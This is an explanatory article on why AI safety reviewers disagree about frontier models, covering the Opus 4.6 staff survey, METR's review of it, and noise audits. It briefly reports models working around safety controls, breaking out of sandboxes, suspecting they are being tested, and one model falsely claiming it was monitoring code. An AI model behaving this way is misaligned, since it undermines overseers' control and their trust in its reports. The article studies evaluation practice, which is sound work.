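# Why safety reviewers reach different verdicts on the same AI model, and how scoring rubrics help

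## What safety reviewers judge and how their verdicts can vary

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, and the biggest developers publish their findings, usually in a system card. This is a long document that comes out with a new model and describes its abilities, its behaviour in tests and the protections around it. It gives a verdict near the front, in a few words, on how much risk the model poses or whether it has reached some level of dangerous ability. The verdict summarises a very large number of test results, and people who read the same results often reach different verdicts. One person may also give different verdicts in March and June without any new evidence.

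### Who reviews, and what they see

A reviewer is a person, or an AI system acting as a judge, that assesses a model and gives a verdict on it. Most reviewing happens inside the company that develops the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a model from May of that year, describes how the company decides. Subject-matter experts write up what the model can do, colleagues comment, and one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final determination. (The title comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for the most serious risks.) OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a process that involves more groups. A model needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public. An internal Safety Advisory Group may look at the determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI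 Foundation's board may oversee them.

Developers invite outside evaluators to take part in safety reviews. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, all tested the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 before its November release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Sometimes outside evaluators review the developer's argument instead of testing the model. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that catastrophic risk from AI-automated research was very low, and concluded that the argument did not adequately support that verdict. An updated version, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, keeps this conclusion. A reviewer can reach it without thinking that the risk is high.

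Expert panels answer narrower questions. For Mythos 5.2, specialists worked through research scenarios with the model's help, and graders scored their reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi's section-by-section reading of the system card, quotes the results. In a scenario on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Reviewers have to decide how worrying the model's help is, given the low feasibility scores.

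AI systems now also do some of the judging. The Opus 4.8 card includes Claude's own review of the card's alignment assessment, the part on whether the model behaves as its developers intend, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a similar review of a risk assessment. Simpler automated judges, such as grading scripts, have been around for longer, and they can consistently return the same wrong score. In a test of whether models can design DNA that slips past the screening at synthesis companies, a script credited Opus 4.8 with seven pathogens out of ten and the generally stronger Mythos Preview with none. Anthropic thinks the script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach that Mythos Preview had taken.

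These reviewers do not all see the same evidence. METR read non-public material for its review of the February report. Anthropic's staff can monitor how the model behaves in the company's daily work, where they caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, while the public gets a summary. Reviewers may also test different versions of a model. According to thezvi, METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Some evidence is unavailable to every reviewer because no one ran the tests. For Opus 4.8's biological risks, Anthropic ran no expert red-teaming (sessions in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model) and no uplift trials (experiments that compare people working with and without the model). It judged Opus 4.8 no more capable than Mythos Preview, which had undergone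 both, and applied the earlier verdict to the new model.

### What a verdict looks like

Some verdicts are a word or phrase on a scale. Anthropic uses such a scale for alignment risk, the risk that a model itself acts against its developers' intentions with catastrophic results. In June, Anthropic (2026) rated this risk "very low" for Claude Sonnet 5, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In July, Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same rating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, raised the rating to "low rather than very low". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept it at "low".

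The same label can cover different levels of risk. Sonnet 5's risk rose, but its label did not change because the higher risk still counted as "very low". In September, Mythos 5.1 got a worse label than the "very low" given to the public version of Mythos 5, even though it did better than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour. Anthropic attributed the worse label to its own increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The label therefore reflects the reviewers' confidence as well as the model's conduct, and a reader comparing two labels cannot tell whether the confidence or the conduct changed.

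Other verdicts are about whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said that stronger safeguards apply. Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it can substitute for the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 reached CB-1 but not CB-2. OpenAI calls its levels High and Critical. Its finding, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is that Astra and Sol are both Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, while only Astra is High for AI self-improvement. Google's wording is more cautious still. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company's assessment "cannot rule out" various thresholds,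 a phrase that can describe the same test results as "not reached".

How the results lead to the verdict is often unclear. thezvi describes Anthropic's decisions at the margin as "a function of vibes", adds that most of them turn out well, and asks what higher score on the biology tests would have triggered CB-2. The complaint is about holistic judgement, in which a reviewer gives a verdict without first scoring the model's properties one by one.

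### Three questions inside one verdict

A single verdict can cover how risky a model is, how useful it is, and whether its use justifies the risk. Two reviewers who think they disagree about the risk may actually disagree about whether the model's use justifies it.

Risk managers in other industries separate some of these judgments. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes risk analysis, which means estimating how likely and how severe the harm is, from risk evaluation, which means comparing that estimate with criteria from the planning stage to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The word "low" could come from either stage, so it might mean that harm is improbable or that it is improbable enough to go ahead.

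Reviewers generally need separate evidence of a model's usefulness and its risk. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the models with solving two open problems in the physics of black holes and with formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A reviewer would want these claims confirmed, since Anthropic is describing its own product, but even if they are all true, they don't show how risky the models are. In cybersecurity, the same result can be evidence of both usefulness and risk. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in Anthropic's test, as Help Net Security reports. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, praised the model for finding bugs that his team could then fix, but an attacker could use the same ability to find bugs to exploit.

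Whether the use justifies the risk depends on who is using the model. Anthropic, for example, releases one model as both Fable and Mythos, with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks many requests in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations that pass a vetting programme can apply for Mythos, which allows more. A reviewer who has to give the model a single verdict must therefore first decide which kind of user to assume.

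### An invented model

To see how a verdict is calculated, suppose reviewers must choose between "release" and "restrict" for a hypothetical model, Model Q, with six attributes. An attribute is one property of the model that is relevant to the verdict.

| Attribute of Model Q | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Usefulness | +3 |
| Research help | Usefulness | +2 |
| Reliability | Usefulness | +1 |
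| Biological misuse | Risk | −3 |
| Cyber misuse | Risk | −2 |
| Deceptive behaviour | Risk | −2 |
| **Sum** | | **−1** |

All the numbers are invented. A sum above zero means "release" and a sum below zero means "restrict". A reviewer who counts everything adds 6 points of usefulness to −7 points of risk, gets −1 and says "restrict". The margin is deliberately thin, so that a reviewer who overlooks any one of the risks would say "release".

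Putting risk and usefulness on one scale is contestable because it assumes that three points of coding can offset three points of biological misuse, even though the people who benefit from the coding are mostly not the people who would suffer the attack. Many would say that no amount of convenience makes up for a catastrophe. Published standards don't settle the question either. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the general risk standard ISO 31000 defines risk broadly enough to include opportunities, while the safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 counts only the probability and severity of harm. They give priority to the Guide 51 definition for frontier AI.

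Simple addition may also understate the effect of deceptive behaviour. Taking off two points may not be enough, because a model that behaves differently under test makes every other score less trustworthy. Anthropic has raised a similar concern about Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

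The argument for the single scale is that someone has to choose between release and restriction, and that choice weighs usefulness against risk even if nobody writes the numbers down. If they are written down, colleagues can at least dispute them.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same thing that ought to agree. It comes in three kinds.

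Level noise arises because some reviewers are harsher than others on every model. Driving examiners differ in the same way. At the same test centre, with candidates who arrive more or less at random, one examiner fails more people than another year after year. If one reviewer subtracts two points from every model's score and a colleague adds two, Model Q gets −3 from the first and +1 from the second. The two reviewers may still rank a set of models in the same order.

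Pattern noise is the variation in verdicts that comes from reviewers reacting differently to particular models, apart from how harsh each reviewer is in general. Two restaurant critics may give the same number of stars on average and agree about most places, but disagree about one with excellent food and slow service because only one of them forgives slow service when the food is good. Similarly, a safety reviewer who used to be a virologist might be unusually hard on Model Q because of its biology score, but no harder than other reviewers on the next model.

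Occasion noise is variation in one reviewer's judgements of the same model at different times. A teacher who marks an essay on a quiet Sunday, then an unmarked copy of it at the end of a pile on Thursday, may well give the two different grades. Occasion noise is easy to miss because each reviewer normally gives only one verdict in a review.

### Differences worth keeping

Some variation in verdicts is wanted, so it falls outside the definition of noise as unwanted variation. Anthropic moved its alignment rating from "very low" to "low" in response to new incidents, as a reviewer should. METR's verdict can differ from that of an ordinary reader of the February report because METR has read documents that the reader has not.

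In harder cases, reviewers disagree even when they share the same evidence. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI systems that automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, which the company defines as doubling its pace. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 does not double the pace. thezvi objects, citing a point estimate of 1.88 times with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, in which 32 of 100 reruns of the statistical model came out at 2 or more. Both positions are consistent with those figures. Anthropic appears to have relied on what it thought most likely, whereas thezvi wants a threshold treated as reached when the evidence cannot exclude it. Averaging their verdicts would hide this disagreement over the burden of proof, which is what a decision-maker most needs to know about.

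A day after the release, according to thezvi, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, to say it had determined that the threshold was met. The policy applies where the company will "observe or expect" the speed-up. The verdict on Mythos 5.2 concerned what that model does now, while the filing relied on what Anthropic expects from later models, so the difference between them isn't occasion noise.

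One way to tell noise from disagreement is to show a reviewer the other verdict, with its reasons, and ask whether they stand by their own. Someone who says "I forgot about the cyber results" had a noisy verdict and will gladly correct it. Someone else may count Model Q's biological misuse at half weight because they trust the safeguards around it. That makes the sum +0.5, so they say "release" and will say the same next month. This reviewer disagrees with the others about how well the safeguards work, and the review should report that disagreement, even though it will look just like pattern noise in a table of scores.

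## Wording the question so that reviewers answer the same one

Reviewers can also reach different verdicts because they understand the question differently. When two people consider whether Model Q is dangerous in biology, one may assume its safeguards are on while the other assumes they are off. More evidence about Model Q won't settle that disagreement, but specifying in the question whether the safeguards are on might.

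Anthropic, for example, surveyed its staff in early 2026 and published the first answers with its own interpretation of them. METR later examined the wording.

### The survey on Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, its rules included a capability threshold for AI research and development, defined as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. In the past, failing Anthropic's automated research tests showed that a model was below the threshold. Opus 4.6 passed most of them. It scored 0.612 on one suite, where a score under 0.6 would have put it below the threshold. Anthropic therefore based its verdict mainly on a survey of sixteen technical staff.

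Earlier surveys concentrated on the heaviest users of the models. This time Anthropic also recruited from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles, explaining that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged, though, that people with little experience of a model can't judge it well.

The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an L4, Anthropic's grade for an entry-level researcher, within three months. Respondents were to assume improvements in tooling and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. Eleven thought the model was unlikely to reach that level in time, three thought it was likely to, and two thought it could already do the job.

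Several of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one. Some, for example, doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either judged the model against an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, become more pessimistic about its abilities. In its summary of the survey, Anthropic says that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could become a replacement within three months.

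Anthropic had not decided beforehand how many positive answers would count against the model. It says only that it would expect "many" positive answers, across most or all of its research areas, from a model that had reached the threshold. This leaves unclear whether five out of sixteen counts as many.

Anthropic said its argument that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold was more tenuous than the one for any earlier model, and it expected later surveys to be harder to interpret. It also published a report on the model's sabotage risk, although its rules required one only for models above the threshold. Besides the survey, it had records of internal use, which contained many research tasks that the model failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward.

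### How the question shifted

The threshold, the survey question and the published result don't quite match.

| Where the wording appears | What the model must be able to do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rules | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher | None stated |
| Survey form | Be a drop-in replacement for an L4 | Within three months, with "modest" scaffolding and tooling improvements |
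| Results in the system card | Replace an L4 in the respondent's own domain | Three months of scaffolding improvements and of work on getting the best out of the model |

The wording of the survey form comes from METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's Risk Report left out the word "modest", and METR's original review listed the omission as a minor issue because it made the result sound slightly stronger than it was. Someone who doubts that modest improvements would be enough may still think a large engineering effort would succeed.

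"Drop-in replacement" is also ambiguous, so two respondents who agreed about Opus 4.6's strengths and weaknesses could still have given different answers. The phrase could mean a system that finishes the tasks a manager would give a new researcher, or one that can hold the job, which involves choosing among vague priorities and noticing when a plan has gone wrong. Opus 4.6 looked much better on the first reading. According to Anthropic, several respondents thought it had enough "raw power" for the work and sometimes finished week-long L4 tasks in less than a day with some hand-holding. Staff also reported that it lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans and lost track of context in large codebases.

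The survey's question about productivity had a similar problem. Estimates of the gain from using Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, and some of that spread may come from respondents measuring different things. In a separate survey on AI at work, METR (2026) distinguished the speed of someone's work from its value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard much faster than they could without it, even though the project hardly needs one. METR's impression is that respondents commonly think of speed, while survey designers usually care about value. It expects changes in speed to overstate changes in value.

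### What METR found wrong with the evidence

In the February Risk Report, Anthropic also relied on the survey. METR found the report's argument inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests of the model and because no one had publicly reported the model automating any key field in the months since its release. If METR had had only the report, it would probably have disagreed with the verdict.

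METR could express both agreement and criticism because it judged each major claim separately on the clarity of the information, the quality of the reasoning, and its own agreement with the claim. If the form had only one box for "do you accept this report?", METR would have had to hide one or the other. The review wasn't fully independent, since METR had given Anthropic a general right to veto publication, but METR says Anthropic made no redactions.

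METR divided its objections into minor issues, which were very unlikely to change the report's conclusion, and significant ones, which introduced meaningful uncertainty about a claim. It classed none as critical, but says it probably would have classed some that way without outside evidence.

One significant issue was that the lowest answer on the scale, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", covered every estimate below 50%. Respondents who put the chance at 2% and at 45% would both have ticked it, while one who put it at 55% would have ticked a different box despite nearly agreeing with the respondent at 45%. The published result would have been 0 of 16 whether all sixteen respondents thought the chance was 1% or 40%, and most people would not call a 40% chance "very low".

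METR also doubted that staff can estimate such things accurately, however the question is worded. Its earlier randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had left it sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their own work. It was especially sceptical when respondents had spent little time with a model and had to guess how much better it could become with more engineering. Better wording can reduce this problem in any survey of this kind but cannot eliminate it.

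METR considered the survey's framing a minor issue. Anthropic had titled the form "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 is the stricter level of safeguards under consideration) and said at the start that the answers would help to rule that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought that the title and opening might nudge employees towards answers that ruled ASL-4 out, though it did not object to Anthropic stating the survey's purpose. It also thought that the table's label might lead employees to understate what the model could do. Nobody tried a neutral version on a comparable group, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

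METR counted the small sample as another minor issue. The sixteen weren't a random sample of Anthropic's researchers, but if they had been, five positive answers would be consistent with about 14% to 56% of all researchers holding that view. Even if the true count were zero out of sixteen, up to about one in six researchers could still hold it.

Two other significant objections concerned the step from the answers to the verdict. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for research in other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it. METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it, for instance by running all the experiments while humans controlled the overall direction. Even sixteen accurate answers about replacing an L4 wouldn't settle whether such a speedup was about to happen.

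### Following up with only some of the respondents

Anthropic had a reasonable motive for its follow-up, since inconsistent answers can mean that a respondent misread something, and a conversation is a good way to find out. METR worried that people might feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a conversation than on a form. It saw only summaries of the exchanges, but it had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone strongly, and it classed the issue as minor.

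Following up with only some reviewers can distort a result even when every conversation is fair. Suppose four of sixteen reviewers think that a model will reach a threshold and twelve think that it won't, but a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Three of the four then say yes, and so do three of the twelve, which makes six yes answers. An organiser who talks only to those six will find the three mistakes among them and report three. The right number is four, but nobody contacted the reviewer who misread the question and said no. The follow-up has still brought the count closer to the right number, but the mistakes it leaves uncorrected all make the risk look lower.

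Some people give a different answer when asked the same question again because of occasion noise, the random variation in a person's judgment from one occasion to the next. Anthropic gave the five respondents with higher-risk answers a chance to change their minds, while the other eleven kept their first answers.

METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered that the threshold was not met. Anthropic had still counted this person among those who thought it was not met, reasoning that they were "clearly answering something different". METR's original review called this a significant issue and proposed a more accurate summary, which the second row below follows.

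| Opus 4.6 survey | Already possible | Likely within three months | Unlikely within three months | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 2 | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| After follow-up | 0 | 0 | 15 | 1 |

METR dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. Anthropic may well have been right about what this respondent meant, but it reported its own inference as the respondent's belief.

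### The Mythos Preview survey and what came after

In April, Anthropic published the results of a similar survey on Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model. Of 18 respondents, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that clarifying conversations with respondents would have lowered these numbers, as they had for Opus 4.6, but it didn't hold any. The Opus 4.6 follow-up is weak evidence for this, because it covered only people whose answers could go down.

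The first answers are the fairer comparison, and they barely changed, from 5 of 16 to 5 of 18, even though Anthropic considered the two models far apart in ability. The headline results rose from 0 of 16 to 5 of 18 almost entirely because of the follow-up. The wording may differ a little between the surveys, and the samples are too small to reveal a trend.

By then Anthropic had also adopted the threshold it would later apply to Mythos 5.2, which covered automating AI research or doubling its pace. Automating now meant being able to replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, but the survey still asked about an entry-level researcher. Replacing one junior person is easier than replacing everyone, so a "no" to the survey question supports a "no" on automation, but it is much weaker evidence about doubling the pace. Anthropic did argue that a model was unlikely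 to double the pace of progress without being able to replace many senior researchers, and that doubling each person's productivity would fall well short of doubling progress because extra research effort brings diminishing returns. Those arguments may be right, but the survey didn't test them.

Anthropic gave the survey little weight this time. It wrote that its verdict rested mainly on the fact that staff had used Mythos Preview extensively and the model did not seem close to being able to replace them. Anthropic described this as a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, based on talking to employees and observing their work, and acknowledged that outsiders would find its basis hard to follow.

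For Opus 4.8 in May, Anthropic ran no new survey. It again relied mainly on day-to-day use, and it published five examples of failures that staff had flagged in a sample of about 5,600 sessions. In one, the model kept telling a user that it was monitoring some code changes when nothing was running. Anthropic also reported a capability index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number and placed Opus 4.8 below Mythos Preview. The July card for Opus 5 reports no survey either. For that model, Anthropic used day-to-day work, the index, and internal measures of how much AI was speeding up its research. The internal measures showed no sustained doubling, though Anthropic withholds some of them for competitive reasons.

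Some of this evidence is better than sixteen survey answers, because failures on real tasks are concrete and a measured speed-up is closer to what the new threshold is about. But the examples were chosen because they were failures, so they can't show how often the model succeeds. The central judgement is that a model "does not seem close" to replacing researchers, with no probability or date attached. METR could at least read the survey's questions and object to them. After the February card, thezvi had already written in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the release was correct, but warned that Anthropic's process was breaking down and was not on track to reliably get the right answer for Opus 5.

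### Writing and testing a better question

An organiser should base the question on the decision it will inform. If a safeguard depends on whether AI has doubled the pace of research, the question should be about the pace of research. The organiser can instead ask about something easier to judge, such as the work of one junior employee, as long as somebody also justifies basing the verdict on that answer.

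The question then has to define the threshold, the time frame and the tooling that reviewers should assume. Here is one way to rewrite the question about Opus 4.6, with invented details:

> Suppose that three engineers spend 1 March to 31 May improving the tools around this model, without retraining it. What is the probability that on 1 June it could complete at least 90% of the tasks that an entry-level researcher in your team does in an ordinary month, to the standard you expect of that person and with no more supervision? Give any number from 0 to 100.

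Each detail, including the 90% share, is open to argument, but people can now argue about it before the survey, so reviewers don't have to settle it privately while filling in the form. Whether the model can do the work today should be a separate question. For Model Q's biological risk, the equivalent details would include who is using the model, which safeguards are on and what counts as serious help.

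The rewritten question asks for a probability because METR recommended either letting respondents give any percentage or adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)". A free percentage is usually better because it shows how close reviewers at 45% and 55% are. But it can suggest more precision than people have. Few reviewers can tell a 3% chance from a 6% one, and METR's doubts about accuracy apply to percentages as much as to boxes. Still, a decision-maker can tell from even a rough number whether "unlikely" meant 5% or 40%. If the three engineers do the work, someone can also compare the forecasts with the result in June.

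METR also recommended more neutral wording, a larger sample, and more detail on what access respondents had to the model and for how long. In practice, neutral wording means keeping the expected answer out of the title and column headings.

The organiser should then try the question on a few people who won't take part in the main survey. Each person answers it, explains it in their own words, and says what would have changed their answer. If a quarter of readers misunderstand a question, a trial with five people has about a 76% chance of including at least one who does. A trial like this might well have revealed the different thresholds that Anthropic found only after it had the results.

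When the answers are in, the organiser should have a short follow-up conversation with each reviewer, which is manageable for a panel of sixteen. Everyone should be asked the same questions, such as "What did you take the threshold to be?" and "What would make you raise or lower your number?" It helps if the person asking has no stake in the release. If the panel is too large for this, the organiser can contact a random sample of the reviewers who gave high answers and another of those who gave low ones, see what share of each sample change their answers, and apply those shares to the rest of each group.

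The published results should give both the first and the revised answers, with the reason for each change. If a reviewer misread the question, the revised answer better reflects their view, but the first is still useful because it shows how clearly the question was worded. If a reviewer never gives a clear answer, the results should list that answer as missing, even when the organiser feels sure what the reviewer meant.

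## Measuring how far reviewers differ from each other and from themselves

A well-worded question removes one cause of disagreement between reviewers. To measure the disagreement that remains, an organiser needs more judgements than an ordinary review produces. If seven reviewers each judge one model once, the organiser can't tell whether the strictest reviewer is harsh in general, harsh on this model or harsh that day. In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein recommend an exercise they call a noise audit.

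### Running a noise audit

Kahneman explained the method to Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. An organisation gives people who do interchangeable work the same realistic case, asks each for a precise answer, such as a sum of money, and measures how much the answers vary. Nobody has to know the correct answer, because if the judgements vary, the errors vary too. At one insurance company, executives expected about 10% variability among their underwriters, but the real figure was about 55%.

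For a safety review, the organiser could prepare a dozen files, each describing one model's test results and safeguards in a few pages. Every reviewer would judge every file, alone and in a different random order, and give both a verdict and a risk score from 0 to 10. The scores are needed because two reviewers who both say "restrict" may still disagree about the risk, with one scoring it 6 and the other 10.

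Reviewers should record their scores before they talk to each other. Ewen, Canessa and colleagues (2026) followed this order in *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis*, where seven wildlife-health experts estimated the disease risks of moving the sihek, a kingfisher extinct in the wild, to a Pacific atoll. All seven had the same information sheets. Each gave a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess and a degree of confidence before seeing the others' anonymous estimates. They then discussed the estimates and could revise their own. An organiser who keeps both rounds can see how much the reviewers disagreed before the discussion and how much it changed their scores.

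Ewen and colleagues summarised disagreement with an index from *Noise*. They divided the gap between two experts' estimates by the average of the two, then averaged the results over all pairs. Scores of 3 and 5 differ by 50% on this index. It is easy to explain to a manager but suits probabilities and prices better than a 0-to-10 scale, because the same two-point gap is 100% between 1 and 3 but only 25% between 7 and 9.

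Kahneman's condition that the people be interchangeable is hard to apply to safety panels, which often include a virologist and a security engineer because they know different things. He told Nesterak that an organisation should want such people to differ when each makes only part of the judgement. An audit should therefore compare reviewers who would all have to answer the same question.

### Sending files back in disguise

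To measure occasion noise, the organiser has to give some files to the same reviewer twice. If the reviewer recognises a file, they may just repeat their first score, perhaps to look consistent. The two scores will then be closer than two fresh judgements would be, and the audit will understate occasion noise. The audit can also overstate it, because a reviewer who has since read ten more files, or news of an incident, may have a good reason to score the model differently.

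The organiser can make a repeated file harder to recognise by leaving several weeks between the two readings, giving the reviewer other files in between, renaming the model, reordering the sections and rewording the text without changing any fact. Rewording may itself affect the score, so it is safer to reword some repeated files lightly and others heavily and compare the results. At the end, the organiser should ask reviewers which files looked familiar. If scores for the recognised files changed less than scores for the others, memory is probably the reason. A famous model is almost impossible to disguise, so the repeated files should describe obscure models or realistic invented ones.

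*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, kept thousands of reviewers from noticing duplicate submissions in 2021. The organisers gave the copies the identification numbers of withdrawn submissions, barred anyone invited to review one copy from seeing the other, and asked the papers' authors to keep the experiment secret. The two copies of each paper went to different people, so the experiment didn't measure occasion noise, the variation in one person's judgments of the same paper at different times.

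AI judges are much easier to test for self-consistency than human reviewers. If the organiser clears the judge's context between runs, the judge can grade the same file twenty times with no memory of its earlier scores.

### The noise equation and a three-model example

Suppose three reviewers each score the risk of models A, B and C on two occasions. The invented numbers below are each reviewer's average score for each model.

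| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Reviewer's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Reviewer 2 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Reviewer 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| **Model's mean** | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

Level noise is calculated from the reviewers' means in the right-hand column. These are 5, 6 and 7, which differ from the overall mean by −1, 0 and +1. The average squared difference is 0.67, which is the level variance.

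To find the pattern noise, we predict each score from the model's mean and the reviewer's usual harshness. Reviewer 3 is one point harsher than average, so the predicted scores are 5, 7 and 9. The actual scores are 4, 8 and 9, which is one point below the prediction for A and one point above it for B. Reviewer 2's scores are one point above the prediction for A and one point below it for B, and reviewer 1's scores match the predictions. Squaring these four one-point differences and averaging over all nine scores gives a pattern variance of 0.44.

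For occasion noise, suppose each average comes from two scores, one a point below the average and the other a point above it. Reviewer 1, for instance, gave model B a 4 and then a 6. The occasion variance is therefore 1.00.

The noise equation adds these variances:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise²

2.11 = 0.67 + 0.44 + 1.00

Occasion noise makes up 47% of the total. In the book, occasion noise is part of pattern noise, so the equation has only two terms on the right. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article that applies the book to radiation oncology, gives this two-term version. With it, pattern noise² would be 1.44 and the total would still be 2.11.

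Mean squared error equals bias² + noise². If all three models were one point riskier than their means in the table, the bias would be 1 and the mean squared error would be 3.11. A noise audit measures only noise², which is 2.11 here, so a panel could pass the audit and still be wrong about every model.

Suppose a score above 5 means "restrict". Reviewer 1 would release model B on the first occasion and restrict it on the second. Reviewer 2's verdicts on models A and B change too. The other six pairs of scores move just as far but don't cross 5, so the verdicts stay the same. If the organiser recorded only verdicts, reviewer 3 would look consistent despite shifting by two points on every model.

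### Why small samples mislead

The split above accurately describes these eighteen scores, but it predicts poorly how the reviewers would score on other models or other days. An average of two scores still contains some occasion noise, which then appears as pattern noise or level noise.

Generalisability theory, a method from educational testing, corrects for this. It treats the models, reviewers and occasions as samples from larger groups and estimates how much variance each contributes. Level noise corresponds to the variance between reviewers, and pattern noise to the interaction between reviewer and model. *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians*, a study of doctors in simulated emergencies, similarly attributes variance between raters to differences in strictness, and the interaction to raters ranking the doctors differently.

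The correction in the example starts with the repeated scores, which lie one point either side of their average. With only two scores, the sum of squared deviations is divided by one rather than two, so the estimated occasion variance is 2.00. Averaging two scores halves that variance to 1.00. The four one-point misses in the table, with the matching correction, also give a variance of 1.00. Occasion noise alone would produce misses of that size, so they are not evidence of pattern noise.

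| Variance | Describing these scores | Estimated for reviewers generally |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Pattern | 0.44 | 0 |
| Occasion | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| **Total** | 2.11 | 2.67 |
| **Occasion noise as a share** | 47% | 75% |

Going by the last column, reviewer 3 may simply have had two bad days when scoring model B. An organiser who relied on the middle column might spend a meeting asking why reviewer 3 distrusts that model. The zero doesn't prove that there is no pattern noise, though. *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of slides from NCME, the US educational-measurement council, notes that these estimates vary from sample to sample. Some come out negative, which a true variance can't be, and analysts often set those to zero.

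This correction requires the returning files. Council of Europe guidance explains that with one observation per cell, an analyst can estimate only the sum of interaction and error, not each one separately.

Other audits may use the same names for different quantities, so readers should check the formulas. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, point out that one formula for pattern noise gives 0.49 even when everyone agrees that 60 of 100 sentences are plausible and 40 are not. That formula measures differences between the sentences, which are not noise. Their replacement takes the standard deviation of the labels for each sentence and measures how much those standard deviations vary. But it gives zero whenever people disagree equally about every sentence, however much they disagree.

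### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa at NeurIPS

In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference ran experiments that resemble a noise audit of holistic verdicts. The organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees, which weighed each paper's soundness, clarity, originality and significance and then recommended acceptance or rejection. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results for the 166 papers that completed the first experiment.

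| 2014 | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee 2 accepted** | 22 | 22 |
| **Committee 2 rejected** | 21 | 101 |

Percentage agreement is the number of matching verdicts divided by the number of cases, here 123 out of 166, or 74%. Because the committees rejected most papers, they would often have agreed by chance. Two committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rates, would have agreed on 61% of them.

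Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In 2014, the two committees agreed on 74.1% of papers, and chance alone would have produced 61.3% agreement, so kappa is (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613), or 0.33. Each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

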